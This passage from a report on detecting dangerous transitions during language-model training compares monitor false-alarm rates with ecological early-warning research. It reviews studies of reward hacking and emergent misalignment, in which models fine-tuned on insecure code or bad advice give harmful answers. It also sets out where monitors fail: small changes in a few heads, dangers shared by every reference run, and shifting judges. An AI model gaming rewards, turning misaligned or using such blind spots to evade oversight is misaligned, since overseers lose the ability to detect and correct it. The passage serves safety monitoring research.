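| 384 heads, Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 17 | 0.34 | 2% |
| 384 heads, false-discovery rate of 10% | 4 | 36 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| One curve, large dangerous change | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 16% |
| One curve, change in a single head | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.002 | 0.04% |

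The whole-network monitor is therefore the best option in the table for large changes and the worst for small ones. Its low background alarm rate is no evidence that it would detect a dangerous mechanism forming in a few attention heads.

### Error rates that researchers have measured

There is no measured false-alarm rate to use in place of these assumptions, because Barez and colleagues know of no complete monitoring system at scale and the PolyPythias prediction test did not measure false alarms.

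The closest figure in the survey concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores during training while the quality of its answers falls. Abahana and others predicted reward hacking from measures such as the diversity of the model's outputs, with an AUC of 0.82. If one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not were picked at random, the first would have the higher risk score 82 per cent of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of the cases that lead to reward hacking would also flag about half of the others.

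Ecologists have studied a similar problem for longer. A fishery or lake approaching a tipping point may recover more slowly from disturbances, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer-lasting, so rising variance can warn of a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how reliable this warning is. They fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a tipping point to each of three data sets. They then simulated each model 500 times and tested whether the variance rose.

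They also tested a method that compares how well the two models fit the data. The table shows the share of approaching collapses that each method caught when false alarms were allowed for 5 per cent of stable systems.

| Data | Measurements | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory experiment | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
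| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three cases, rising variance was no better than chance as a warning sign. Raising the required detection rate increased false alarms to 49, 81 and 93 per cent of the stable simulations. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best-case test, because the simulated systems met the assumptions behind the warning signs. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent over a whole run, a monitor that applied the method to 384 heads would raise about 19 false alarms.

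The model comparison did better because it looked for a specific kind of change. A training monitor could improve in the same way only if its designers knew how the dangerous mechanism develops.

Boettiger and Hastings also point out that researchers had tested warning signs mainly on systems known to be approaching a transition, and so had largely overlooked false alarms. A stable system can also collapse by chance, and in hindsight the fluctuations that caused the collapse can look like a warning. Retrospective studies of networks likewise select cases where a transition is known to have happened. To measure false alarms, researchers would also have to look for warning signs of mechanisms that never formed.

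Ordinary trends can cause false alarms too. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) tested smooth growth and decay curves with added noise but no tipping points. In 11 of the 24 listed combinations of curve and noise, both variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between neighbouring measurements) rose as if a transition were near. S-shaped growth was one of the curves that produced these false signals. Subtracting the trend removed all of them, but rescaling the data removed none.

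Learning curves have strong trends, so a training monitor would need a similar correction. But a slow dangerous change is itself a trend, and Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether removing trends can also remove genuine warnings.

### Whether harmful transitions look different

A monitor could ignore benign transitions if harmful ones left a distinctive trace. The best place to look for such a trace so far is emergent misalignment, because researchers can produce it on purpose and test the model at every checkpoint. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

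Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Until step 8 of 40 in one DeepSeek run, the model's answers stayed about as well aligned as those of a copy trained on secure code. Their alignment then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task.

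Here the harmful change was fairly sudden and came after the intended one. But the researchers saved only about eight checkpoints per run, so they could not see how abrupt it was. The timing also varied. In Qwen3-235B, the other consistently affected model, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The evidence comes from the models' answers, so it does not show whether the change looked unusual inside the network.

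When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, and much earlier in learning the task. Stopping training early could not prevent this and still keep 90 per cent of what the models had learned. The advice closely resembled the harms in the test, so learning the task and becoming misaligned largely coincided, and a monitor would have no separate harmful transition to detect.

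Evidence from inside the network is less encouraging. Turner and others (2025) reported that the direction of the weight updates changed sharply when emergent misalignment appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They found a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in harmful answers and did not recur in later phases. The direction of the updates oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

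The model's behaviour at first suggested that it realigned after about 40 good examples and then resisted further misalignment, but this was largely because the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The study covers only one base model, so it does not rule out an internal signature in others, but it shows that an apparent signature in one run may not be reliable.

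A detector built for a known harm may do better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect data. A feature associated with a misaligned persona became active when 5 per cent of the data was incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared at somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. Because this compares mixtures of data, it does not show how much earlier the feature would give warning within a single training run.

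### Comparing with reference runs

Developers could train similar models without the suspected cause of harm and raise an alarm only when the new run departs from them. Schreiber and Goldstein made this kind of comparison using matching models fine-tuned on secure code. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, so they counted only the extra deterioration in the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

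Suppose that, in the worked example, the monitor could use reference runs to dismiss nine in ten benign transitions. With the Bonferroni correction, it would then raise about two alarms per run, and 16 per cent of them would be for the dangerous transition. This matches the whole-network curve's performance on large changes, and the monitor could still detect changes in single heads.

The main obstacle is the compute needed for repeated runs. Fine-tuning for 40 steps is easy to repeat, but pretraining a large model is not. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, and even their ten runs per size give only a rough estimate of normal variation. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent when comparing one run with nine others, a monitor would need a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations, whereas 3.1 would be enough if the normal range were known exactly.

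Smaller models could serve as references that take less compute to train, but they may not go through the same transitions at the same times. Comparing a run with reference runs also cannot reveal a danger that forms in all of them. For example, the evil persona direction in OLMo-3 emerged during ordinary pretraining, so it would probably look normal when compared with similar runs.

### Ignoring expected transitions

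A monitor could also keep a list of known transitions and raise no alarm when one happens at the expected time. For instance, Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts when induction heads should form. The monitor could treat the expected changes in attention around that time as benign and raise an alarm if they came much later than predicted or affected the wrong heads.

This works only for transitions that researchers understand well enough to predict, which so far are few. The rest would still raise alarms, and most of them would presumably be benign. A monitor that ignored every change while the induction heads formed would also miss anything dangerous that formed at the same time, so the list of expected transitions would have to specify which components should change and by how much.

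Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree can reduce false alarms without such a list. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* reports that a simple rule for predicting COVID-19 outbreaks raised 617 false alarms, about 63 per cent of all its alarms. A method that combined several data sources raised 110 false alarms. A training monitor would need different kinds of sources, such as a feature's activity and the model's answers. Even if these agreed, that would not show that a real change is dangerous.

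### Using alarms to choose checkpoints

The number of alarms matters less if an alarm only prompts a closer look at a saved checkpoint and does not interrupt training. Drug-safety researchers already work this way. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how they can rank possible side effects by estimated risk and investigate only a fixed number from the top of the list. A training team could likewise decide in advance to examine only 20 checkpoints, however many alarms there are.

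The ranking would have to beat simpler ways of choosing checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints picked at random from 154 would include any particular one 13 per cent of the time. If harmful behaviour persists once it has formed and a test can reliably detect it, a team could find it through regular testing, without any alarms. The team could then locate the first checkpoint where it appears with about eight tests, by halving the range each time. Alarms would be most useful for directing slower work that a team cannot repeat at every checkpoint, such as tracing a mechanism through the network.

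Ranking by size would also favour large benign transitions over small dangerous ones. A team could reserve some inspections for randomly chosen checkpoints, which would show how often the monitor misses a problem.

Inspection can give a wrong answer too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a model's measured rate of misalignment depends on the prompts, the threshold for counting an answer as harmful and the judge, which is usually another language model. A team that changed any of these between checkpoints could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.
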